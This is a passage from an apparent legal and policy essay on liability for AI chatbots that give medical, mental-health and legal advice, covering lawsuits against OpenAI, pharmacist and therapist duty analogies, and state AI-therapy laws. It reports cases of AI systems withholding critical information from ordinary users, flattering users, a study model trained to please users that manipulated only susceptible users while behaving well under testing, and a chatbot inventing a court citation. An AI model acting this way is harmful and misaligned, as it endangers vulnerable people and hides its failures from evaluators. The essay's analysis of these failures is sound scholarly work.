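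A specific warning would normally make reliance less reasonable, but the dose that followed it here could have suggested to Nelson that the system had considered the danger and found a safe amount. A court would have to read the answer as a whole. It might also ask whether someone mixing drugs without medical supervision was entitled to rely on a chatbot at all. Nelson's age and his long use of ChatGPT would help his parents argue that he was.

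The third suit concerns a Chinese woman with epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that prevented her seizures and was keeping her alive. A dosing schedule is advice that is ready to follow, so it looks like tier 3 regardless of the terms of use. The strength of the claim will depend on facts such as whether she had a specialist to ask and whether ChatGPT told her to consult one.

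All three suits accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, which avoids some of the argument about reliance. The claimants still have to show that the advice caused the injury, which requires evidence that the person acted on it. Nelson's lawyers also use product law. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project told Dataconomy (2026) that OpenAI had released a defective product knowing that people used it as "a de facto medical triage system". If she can prove that OpenAI knew this, that would also support a reliance claim, because it would show that OpenAI expected people to act on the answers.

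### What OpenAI forbids and what it offers

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a suitable licensed professional is involved. Some journalists took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed and that it would continue to help people understand health information.

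In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them. The company said the product was meant to support medical care and was not for diagnosis or treatment. In the announcement, which Dupré quotes in *Not a Doctor*, OpenAI also said that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Nelson's parents want the court to pause the product's release.

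The policy and the product are technically consistent, because the policy restricts what customers do with OpenAI's services and explaining a cholesterol result need not require a licence. But people have little apparent reason to upload their records except to get answers tailored to them. A court that judges a company by everything it tells the public would probably give more weight to the product than to the policy. The October rule is also awkward for deployers. A pharmacy that built a missed-dose service on OpenAI's model with no pharmacist involved would probably break the rule, although its customers could get similar help from ChatGPT directly.

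### The danger of telling patients too little

A company can reduce the risk of giving wrong medical answers by making its assistant vague. Gringras calls this "defensive AI" and thinks it can be just as dangerous as giving wrong answers. He gives the example of a woman with persistent headaches, failing peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss, which can be signs of a tumour of the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. The chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, and suggests that she see a doctor if the symptoms continue. When a physician describes the same symptoms, the chatbot names the tumour as a main concern and recommends an urgent scan.

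Gringras bases this on IatroBench, his preregistered test of six leading models. He reports that the models withheld critical information from ordinary users but gave it freely to people who said they were physicians or wrote like them. He found the most severe withholding with signs of cancer, stroke and heart emergencies.

This would make a design-defect claim easier, because the company already supplies the safer alternative to doctors. Gringras also thinks causation is a smaller obstacle than it appears. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The Washington court allowed the claim, even though he would probably have died anyway. A patient who stayed home because of a vague answer might make a similar argument in a state that accepts this rule.

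He adds that conversations with AI leave an exact transcript, whereas patients and doctors often disagree about what was said in a consultation. The bromide case suggests some caution, because a transcript helps only if the user can find it, or if the company has kept it and a court orders its release.

IatroBench shows that the models could have given more information, but not that the physician's version would have helped the woman. Part of the difference may come from clinical wording, which can prompt a more technical answer, rather than from withholding. A longer list of possible diagnoses might not help much, since people in the Oxford experiment often ignored correct suggestions. A plain instruction to get an urgent appointment, with a sentence explaining why, would probably help more.

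An invented example shows why regulators should count omissions as well as errors. Suppose 1,000 people describe symptoms that could indicate a tumour, and 10 of them have one. A vague assistant leads 3 of the 10 to see a doctor promptly, along with 60 of the other 990. A direct assistant leads 8 of the 10 to go, along with 300 of the others. The direct assistant gets 5 more people diagnosed promptly, but it also sends 240 more people without tumours to a doctor, or 48 for each additional prompt diagnosis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the delay matters and how scarce appointments are. The vague assistant might never write a false sentence, so it would pass a test that looked only for false statements, and regulators who relied on that test would not consider this trade-off.

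The FDA's rules may encourage vague answers to patients. If a company wants to argue that its chatbot has no medical purpose, each full assessment the chatbot gives a patient weakens its case. Giving the same assessment to a doctor is less risky for the company. Gringras points out that this hurts people without a doctor most. He cites a figure of more than 580,000 health questions a day to AI systems from areas of the US with poor access to hospitals.

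### Borrowing the pharmacist's duty

One proposal for questions about medicines is to give AI companies the duties that American courts have developed for pharmacists. Like chatbots, pharmacists often advise people without having examined them. Their duties fall between a publisher's and a doctor's.

In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy had a computer record of a customer's allergy to aspirin and similar drugs. It supplied one of those drugs without warning her, and she had a reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or telephone her doctor, because it already had the information and a warning would have been easy. Under the same reasoning, a chatbot would have to use what the user has written in the conversation, but the company would not have to investigate the user's medical history.

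*Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002) comes closest to a reliance test. A pharmacy gave a customer a short list of a drug's side effects that left out a serious one, and the Massachusetts court held the pharmacy liable because a patient could reasonably have taken the list to be complete. If the pharmacy had given him no list, it might have had no duty to warn him. Nelson's parents could use similar reasoning, since a chatbot that warns of a danger and then names a dose appears to have assessed the danger.

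The Indiana case *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) concerned a customer who refilled prescriptions for an addictive drug much faster than his doctor had directed. The court held that the pharmacist had a duty to stop refilling them. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may be able to detect a similar pattern of increasing drug use. Unlike a pharmacist, however, a chatbot can't withhold the pills. It can only refuse to discuss them, and the user may already have them. Looking for such patterns also requires keeping records, which could discourage people from asking questions. The Petrie-Flom Center wants developers to look for risks across all users without tracking individuals.

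The Petrie-Flom Center derives a similar standard from the duties of doctors. Doctors may not prescribe illegal drugs such as heroin, but they may advise a patient on reducing the danger of taking them. On this view, an assistant should explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but refuse to explain how to make methamphetamine. It should also refer users to addiction specialists, so that it is not their only source of advice.

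The pharmacist's duty works well for interactions between medicines, where authoritative references exist and a good answer is fairly standard. It is less useful as a guide for a symptom such as double vision, because a careful pharmacist would usually send that customer to a doctor. That referral would still have been the right answer for the Swiss patient.

### Three products on the reliance tiers

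The table places three kinds of medical assistant on the ladder.

| Product | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program that lists treatments for kidney failure for a specialist, with the guideline behind each | 2 | The specialist has the training, the sources and the time to check. |
| A consumer health product that reads a patient's own records | Usually 3, and 4 for serious symptoms | The provider invites personal questions, and most patients cannot check the answers. |
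| A general-purpose chatbot | 1 to 4, depending on the question | It explains what a virus is and also tells people whether to go to hospital. |

The tiers match the statutory exemption for the specialist's program. They also support stricter rules for an urgent version of it, because a doctor with two minutes to act has little more ability than a patient to check the advice. Software for patients falls in a higher risk tier than software for doctors, even if both run on the same model.

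They are less successful at separating the consumer health product from the general chatbot. A man with chest pain cannot check the answer from either. If only the health product carried tier 4 duties, its maker could avoid them by closing it and letting people ask the general chatbot, which may not have their records or the same safeguards. The duties to ask about danger signs and send people for urgent care should therefore apply to any assistant that answers questions about symptoms, if its provider knows that many people ask them. OpenAI meets this condition, since it published the number itself. The health product would still need additional testing, because reading somebody's records can introduce new errors, such as missing an allergy that the patient reasonably assumed the assistant had seen.

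Anyone can type that they are a doctor, and IatroBench suggests that some patients would get better information by doing so. A company that sells a tool only to hospitals can confirm who its users are and reasonably expect them to check its advice. The provider of a public chatbot usually cannot, so it should not get the lighter duties of tier 2 merely because a user claims to be medically qualified.

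## Mental-health assistants

Claimants in the medical lawsuits say someone acted on particular advice, such as a dose or a suggestion to rest at home. Many mental-health complaints contain no such specific allegation. Suppose a recently divorced man talks to an assistant for two hours every night. It agrees that his sister has treated him badly, remembers everything he tells it, and is always available. After three months he has stopped answering his sister's calls. The assistant may never have told him anything false or told him to do anything.

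When a user is harmed by his attachment to an assistant and its constant agreement, it is hard to call this reliance on advice. If he later becomes suicidal and the assistant carries on chatting, the problem is its failure to respond to a crisis. Someone who is lonely or losing touch with reality may also depend on an assistant far more than other people do, but their distress makes it harder to argue that a sensible person would have trusted it, which is the usual test.

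### A chatbot built for therapy

The best evidence that a chatbot can help comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025) reports that among the 106 people who used it, symptoms fell on average by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders.

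These are large improvements, but some people on a waiting list also get better, so not all of the improvement is due to the chatbot. The trial also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist, and the researchers concluded that Therabot still needed a clinician's oversight. The trial therefore supports a supervised product for people with known conditions, but provides little evidence about general-purpose assistants, which people use for the same problems without a clinician.

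### General chatbots in a crisis

California Insider's *Lawsuit Blames ChatGPT for California Teen’s Death* mentions a RAND Corporation study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude responded to questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level. At lower levels, they did not reliably distinguish dangerous questions from fairly harmless ones.

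Hints are harder to recognise than plain statements. Advocate Magazine describes tests by Moore and colleagues (2025) in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked a factual question that suggested a suicide plan. The chatbot only answered the question. In another test, the user believed they were dead and could not understand why people were treating them normally. The chatbot invited the user to say more, where a therapist would have questioned the belief.

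Training can make this worse. Williams and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained a chatbot to win approval from simulated users, and it told "Pedro", a fictional user addicted to methamphetamine, to take a small amount to get through the week. Advocate Magazine wrongly presents this as a test of chatbots in general. More worryingly, the researchers found that such a model could learn to manipulate the few susceptible users and behave properly with everyone else, so a regulator who tested it on average users might find nothing wrong.

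Tests that use single messages also miss failures that emerge over long conversations. In a 2025 statement quoted by California Insider, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions". A distressed person who talks to a chatbot for hours is therefore using it when its safeguards may be more likely to fail.

Developers have replaced the models used in all these studies, and OpenAI now has a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But in October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated that version an "unacceptable risk", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). In conversations about suicide, disordered eating and impaired reality, the teen version did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

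### Emotional dependence

In a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, but the participants decided how much to use it. Those who used it most reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others. Lonely people may simply have used it more, so the study does not confirm that heavy users developed compulsive reliance, although Advocate Magazine treats it as confirmation.

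Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. People may therefore rely more on assistants that serve them worse, which makes users' trust a poor guide to quality.

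OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people. The estimate makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it could not foresee such users, and suggests that it has some ability to recognise them.

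### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT "wasn't just providing information" but was building a relationship with him and drawing him away from people who could have supported him. Other families brought similar claims. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of these cases so one judge could manage them together. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination blamed ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree, and its constant availability.

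By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the latest suits is over the death in April of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father alleges that a conversation about a Roman philosopher turned into dark discussions of life and death. When Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. It later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. His father told KQED that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). A court could not check that belief against a record the way it could check a statement about an airline's refund policy.

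Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning organisation that represents the Habibs, announced two other suits at the same time. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Both allege that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis. Works's claim seems closer to reliance on advice, and Hill's closer to attachment.

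The same week, eight US states sued OpenAI, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Another complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026).

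No court appears to have decided at trial or on appeal whether a chatbot company owes such users a duty of care. The closest ruling is Judge Conway's in *Garcia*, which let a negligence claim continue despite Character.AI's argument, quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that the complaint alleged no "cognizable legal duty". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written after *Garcia* settled, reports that the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but that dispute was about a parallel state-court case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Focal News reports that OpenAI and the families still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product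 or a service.

### Which claims need reliance

The families' lawyers have mostly chosen claims that do not require showing that trusting ChatGPT was reasonable. The table summarizes the usual rules in American law, though details vary by state.

| Claim | Is reliance necessary? |
|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | Yes. The user must have justifiably relied on false information. |
| Negligent design or operation | No, but the conversations must have contributed to the harm. |
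| Defective design | No, but the defect must have contributed to the harm. |
| Failure to warn | Not on an answer, but a warning must have been likely to change what somebody did. |
| Unlicensed practice | Not to show a breach, but someone claiming damages must link the treatment to an injury. |
| Consumer deception | Usually yes for a private claimant, and usually no for a state. |
| Failure to protect a third party | No. The victim may never have used the chatbot. |

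*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines' product claim depends partly on what an ordinary consumer would expect. This helps the Raines because an ordinary consumer would not expect a homework tool to encourage suicide, even if confiding in one may be unwise.

Plaintiffs may find causation harder to prove than reliance. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a complaint that ChatGPT persuaded Austin Gordon that he should not choose to live. Gordon had already told it that he was sad and had discussed his mental health with it in detail. OpenAI could argue that he might have died anyway. His family would need evidence, from the chat logs or from people who knew him, that the conversations changed what he did.

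### What a therapist would owe

A human therapist must assess the risk of suicide with the skill of a competent professional and take reasonable steps to reduce it, which may include arranging more frequent sessions or a hospital stay. A therapist also must not exploit a patient's dependence or suddenly abandon the patient. A company, however, can withdraw a chatbot overnight. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users were so upset that the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

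People who are not therapists often owe much less. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like a pastor than a psychiatrist, since it has no professional relationship with its users and no control over them. The families can reply that they accuse ChatGPT of making the danger worse, not only of failing to get help. Negligence law has always imposed liability more readily for causing harm than for failing to rescue someone, so this reply is stronger where ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusions than where it only failed to recognize a crisis.

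Therapists may also have a duty to people they have never met. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at a university hospital in California that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later he killed her.

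In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning the victim or telling the police. The court accepted that breaking a patient's confidence could discourage people from seeking treatment, but it gave more weight to the victim's safety. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. English law has no equally broad rule. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a child killed by a psychiatric patient, largely because the hospital could not have identified the child beforehand.

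### When a chatbot company might have to warn

A suit filed in San Francisco in April 2026 tests how far these ideas might reach. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges in her *Complaint* (2026) that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea that threatened a trillion-dollar industry. She says he stalked her. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that she alleges OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 because of an automated safety flag, but a human reviewer restored it. She says she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse in November. Police arrested him in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

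OpenAI, by contrast, said it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs. This early order addressed the immediate danger and did not find that OpenAI had owed her a duty.

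The dates matter because a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* depends on knowing about a serious threat to an identifiable person. The clearest trigger would be an employee reading such a threat in a conversation. A credible notice from the potential victim should also count, at least if the company can match it to an account. It is less clear that a threat should count when only the model has processed it. Excluding all such threats would let a company avoid the duty by employing no reviewers, but including them all would require it to act on a huge number of false alarms.

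Suppose a company scans the conversations of 10 million users, 100 of whom are planning violence. Its software detects 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users is planning violence. Reporting every flag to the police would send officers to the homes of thousands of people who are not, such as novelists and angry teenagers. A reasonable duty would require trained people to review the most serious flags promptly and to warn somebody only when they find a credible threat. The company would still have to search private conversations, which may make people less willing to discuss violent thoughts they would never act on.

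### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

Illinois has largely avoided these questions by keeping AI out of therapy. In August 2025 it passed a law that prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Professionals can use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes, provided they remain responsible for it. They cannot let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate with clients as a therapist would. A professional must approve any treatment plan written by AI. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

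The Illinois law would apparently prevent a clinic in Chicago from offering Therabot as a treatment, even if a psychologist read every conversation. Its effect on ChatGPT is less certain. The law defines therapy to include services meant to improve mental health, which could cover many ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. But it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist. Illinois may therefore have banned a type of product that has evidence from a randomised trial while still allowing one that nobody designed or tested for therapy.

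Supporters of a ban can reply that one small trial does not justify selling therapy to the public, and that a ban at least stops companies from advertising an unproven chatbot as a therapist. This is reasonable for companies that copy Therabot's claims without its safeguards. But the ban does not help someone who tells a general-purpose assistant about their depression because they face a six-month wait for a therapist.

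Advocate Magazine reports that Nevada also bars AI from doing a therapist's work, while Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires disclosures, testing and consultation with licensed professionals. California regulates companion chatbots whether or not anyone calls them therapists. Since January 2026, their operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and people injured by a violation can sue. California's approach fits the evidence better because it is based on how people use a product rather than on its label. Bloomberg Law reports that California also prohibits AI from implying that its medical advice comes from a licensed person.

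### A duty of care set by statute

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to give chatbot developers and deployers a duty of care towards minors. They would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm when they design, develop and operate their products, test those products for risks to minors, and publish the results. The group notes that no federal law specifically requires such precautions or testing, and that companies can abandon voluntary commitments that become inconvenient.

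Under such a statute, a child's parents would no longer have to argue about whether OpenAI resembles a hospital, a pastor or a publisher, the question that has occupied the courts since *Garcia*. They would still have to prove breach and causation, but published test results could make breach easier to prove. Because the duty would not depend on reliance, it would also cover an assistant that fosters an unhealthy attachment without giving advice.

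The proposal's weakness is that its duty covers only people under 18, while Hill, Works and the man with the sleep apnoea delusion are adults. Extending the duty to adults is harder to justify because they are normally entitled to spend their time as they like, including with a chatbot. Legislators could limit an adult duty to serious danger that the company knows about or should recognise, and exclude ordinary loneliness. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a vague standard for a company with over a billion users, because some of them will foreseeably react badly to almost anything.

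### Whether dependence raises the duty or defeats the claim

*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes a claim by a man who had told ChatGPT that he had bipolar disorder. He looks like a clear case for tier 4 of the reliance ladder. People in a manic episode may be unable to recognise that their plans are unrealistic, and those who think their relatives are plotting against them are unlikely to ask them for a second opinion. The man's disclosure is similar to the pharmacy's record of its customer's allergy in *Happel*, so the provider's duty would increase. The assistant should look for signs of mania, stop endorsing grand plans and encourage him to contact his doctor.

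This approach gives the most protection to the people most likely to suffer harm, but it gives a company reasons to avoid them. An assistant might refuse to continue once a user mentions a diagnosis, even if he only wants help with his CV. Or the company might remove the assistant's memory, which would let it notice him getting worse. To prevent this, the company's duty would have to cover what it should recognise as well as what it chooses to record, and regulators would have to count unnecessary refusals as failures.

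A court applying an objective test could instead hold that no sensible person would let a chatbot decide whether he had made a world-changing discovery, so any claim that depends on reasonable reliance would fail. This test keeps liability predictable for companies and respects adults' responsibility for their own choices. But the most severely ill users would fare worst, as credulous users do in other claims. A company that had made a user dependent could also cite that dependence as proof that he was foolish to trust its product.

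Courts have some ways to soften the objective test. They judge a child against a sensible child of the same age, which would help Mathias Habib's father. Many American courts also make some allowance for mental illness when deciding whether an injured person was careless. Justifiable reliance depends on the person's own abilities, so a claimant with bipolar disorder might satisfy it where he would fail a stricter test. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in custody. The House of Lords halved the damages but held that the police were still liable despite his deliberate act, because they had a duty to prevent it.

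As with credulous users, it is better to let dependence raise the provider's duties in advance and to leave the objective test to courts hearing claims about false statements. Tier 4 then rests on the user's vulnerability and on what the provider should have noticed, and hardly at all on whether the user was entitled to rely on the assistant. The ladder still identifies the right people to protect, but the reason for protecting them does not come from the cases on bankers and surveyors.

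A product like Therabot would belong in tier 4 from the first message, because it invites people who are ill to depend on it. A general-purpose assistant would enter tier 4 when a conversation shows serious distress or a loss of contact with reality, and its provider would have to prepare for this. Testing it on single questions would not be enough, because safeguards can weaken over long conversations and attachment takes weeks to develop. The tests would have to last at least that long, with clinicians ready to step in if a participant got worse.

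## Legal assistants

Someone who gives up a claim because a lawyer says they have no case is more clearly relying on advice than someone who is emotionally attached to a chatbot. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court held a lawyer and his firm liable for $649,500 for such advice, although they had never charged for it or agreed to take the case.

### Being told there is no case

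John Togstad went into hospital in August 1971 with a bulging artery in his head. A surgeon fitted a clamp to an artery in his neck to close it gradually over several days. Two days later, with the clamp half closed, Togstad could not speak or move. About an hour passed before the surgeon arrived and opened the clamp. Togstad never regained his speech, and his right arm and leg remained severely paralysed.

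About 14 months after he entered hospital, his wife Joan described these events to Jerre Miller, a lawyer neither of them knew. Miller took notes and asked questions for most of an hour. By her account, he said he did not think they had a case but would discuss it with his partner. She understood that he would call if he changed his mind, and he never called. She waited a year before seeing another lawyer, and by then the two-year time limit for medical malpractice claims had passed.

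Miller remembered telling her only that his firm would not be interested in the case. But he also said he had told her that the firm was not expert in medical malpractice and that she should promptly get another opinion. The jury found him negligent and awarded $610,500 to John and $39,000 to Joan.

The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the award. Under its test, quoted in *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), a lawyer-client relationship arises when someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer "in circumstances in which a reasonable person would rely on such advice". The Togstads also had to prove that Miller was careless and that they would have won the malpractice case.

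Suppose Joan Togstad had typed the same story into a chatbot and received the same answer. The test would not cover her, because it requires a lawyer. Negligent misrepresentation would not help her much either, since section 552 of the *Restatement* covers guidance in business transactions. A court might also doubt that it was reasonable to give up such a large claim because of a chatbot's opinion, when many lawyers offer a free first meeting.

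But what Miller left out probably did the most damage. Mrs Togstad still had about ten months to sue when she met him. An assistant that wrongly called her claim weak but told her the deadline and urged her to see a malpractice lawyer before it would have done her much less harm. Developers can fairly easily make an assistant give these warnings, provided it asks where and when the injury happened.

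This kind of mistake is also easy to miss, because someone who drops a good claim never goes to court, so no judge or opponent finds out that the advice was wrong. When an assistant encourages somebody to bring a bad claim, the other side notices at once.

### Nippon Life's claim against OpenAI

Such encouragement is the subject of a complaint that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre, whom Nippon insured through her employer, had claimed disability benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon stopped paying in November 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

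A year later, she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the case because of errors in the settlement. He replied that the release she had signed made this impossible. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, that he had dismissed her perspective, and that he was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. In it, she argued that the lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had not known all the terms.

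The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By Nippon's count, she filed another 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in that case. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 more motions and similar documents. She also asked the judge 14 times to accept disputed facts as established. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina, but that court made no such decision. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about it, ChatGPT gave the same citation and summarised the imaginary decision.

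Nippon makes three claims against OpenAI:

- Interference with a contract. OpenAI allegedly knew about the settlement, because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT, and induced her to break it.
- Abuse of process. ChatGPT allegedly helped her to use court procedures for harassment and revenge.
- Unlicensed practice of law. ChatGPT allegedly gave legal advice and drafted court documents in Illinois without a licence.

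Nippon wants about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It has also asked the court to ban OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued ChatGPT is not a person and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It also said users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice.

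According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Nippon replies that it is suing the company, not the chatbot. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Nippon also cites a report in which OpenAI described AI agents that had hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answers that persistence does not prove desire. It has a point, because engineers often describe software as if it had goals, and such a description hardly proves that OpenAI wanted a customer to break a settlement.

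OpenAI can consistently praise ChatGPT's legal help and describe it as a mere text predictor, because a book of legal forms is also useful without having intentions. Kalish thinks these positions conflict, but OpenAI has more trouble reconciling its claim that ChatGPT "advances access to justice" with its term against using ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice, since people who cannot afford a lawyer need a substitute.

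The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on the motion since.

### A claimant who never relied on the advice

Dela Torre relied on ChatGPT's drafts and filed them, and Nippon had to pay lawyers to answer them. Nippon never relied on anything ChatGPT wrote, and Dela Torre's reliance matters to its case mainly because it led to those legal fees.

Two common defences are therefore much weaker. OpenAI's terms may bind Dela Torre, but Nippon never agreed to them. OpenAI gains little by showing that she was foolish to trust ChatGPT, because Nippon itself argues that the filings were baseless.

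If Dela Torre sued OpenAI herself, her main obstacle would probably be showing that she relied on ChatGPT reasonably. Her lawyer had given her the right answer in writing, and a judge soon confirmed it. But ChatGPT allegedly accused the lawyer of gaslighting her, which would have given her a reason to distrust the best check she had on its advice. Stanford Law School's article claims that ChatGPT told her the lawyer's advice was wrong. The complaint instead describes a judgement about his tone and motives, though someone in her position could easily have taken it as a judgement about the law. A careful adviser would have asked to see the settlement and suggested a second opinion from another lawyer.

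Reliance tiers could still have protected Nippon indirectly, since an assistant that plainly told Dela Torre her claim was over might have prevented most of the filings. But a regulator would miss the $300,000 unless it judged the seriousness of a mistake by the costs to the other side of a dispute as well as the harm to users.

### Who counts as practising law

Illinois has two laws against unlicensed legal practice, according to Kalish. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, applies to unlicensed persons, and a 1917 law bans corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 law looks like the more obvious fit, but Nippon sued OpenAI under the Attorney Act. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a person, but this does not fully rebut the claim, because OpenAI is a company and the law generally treats companies as persons.

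Kalish thinks it would clearly have been unlicensed practice if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. Pierga reaches a similar conclusion by applying *Togstad* to ChatGPT as if it were human. That comparison shows how personal the advice was, but *Togstad* concerns when a lawyer owes someone a duty, not who may practise law.

In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court said that the licensing rule protected the person being represented from the mistakes and ignorance of "pretenders". Nippon, which was Dela Torre's opponent, is instead using the rule to complain that she received too much help.

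### Lawyers who file invented cases

Courts have been much quicker to deal with lawyers who trust chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judge penalised the lawyers for bad faith because they kept defending the cases after he questioned whether they existed. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, another federal judge found nearly 30 defective citations in one brief.

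Courts can sometimes sanction lawyers without finding bad faith. Rule 11 of the federal court rules requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry in the circumstances, which is close to a test of reasonable reliance. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and knows that the court will expect it. Early offenders said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, or had thought it worked like a legal database. Those excuses have become much weaker since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state bars told lawyers to understand these tools before using them. The outcome still depends on the facts. In *United States v. Cohen*, the court imposed no penalty because nobody had proved bad faith.

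A lawyer who had to compensate a client for such a mistake would probably struggle to recover the money from the AI company because, as in *Steel*, the person who relied on the statement could easily have checked it.

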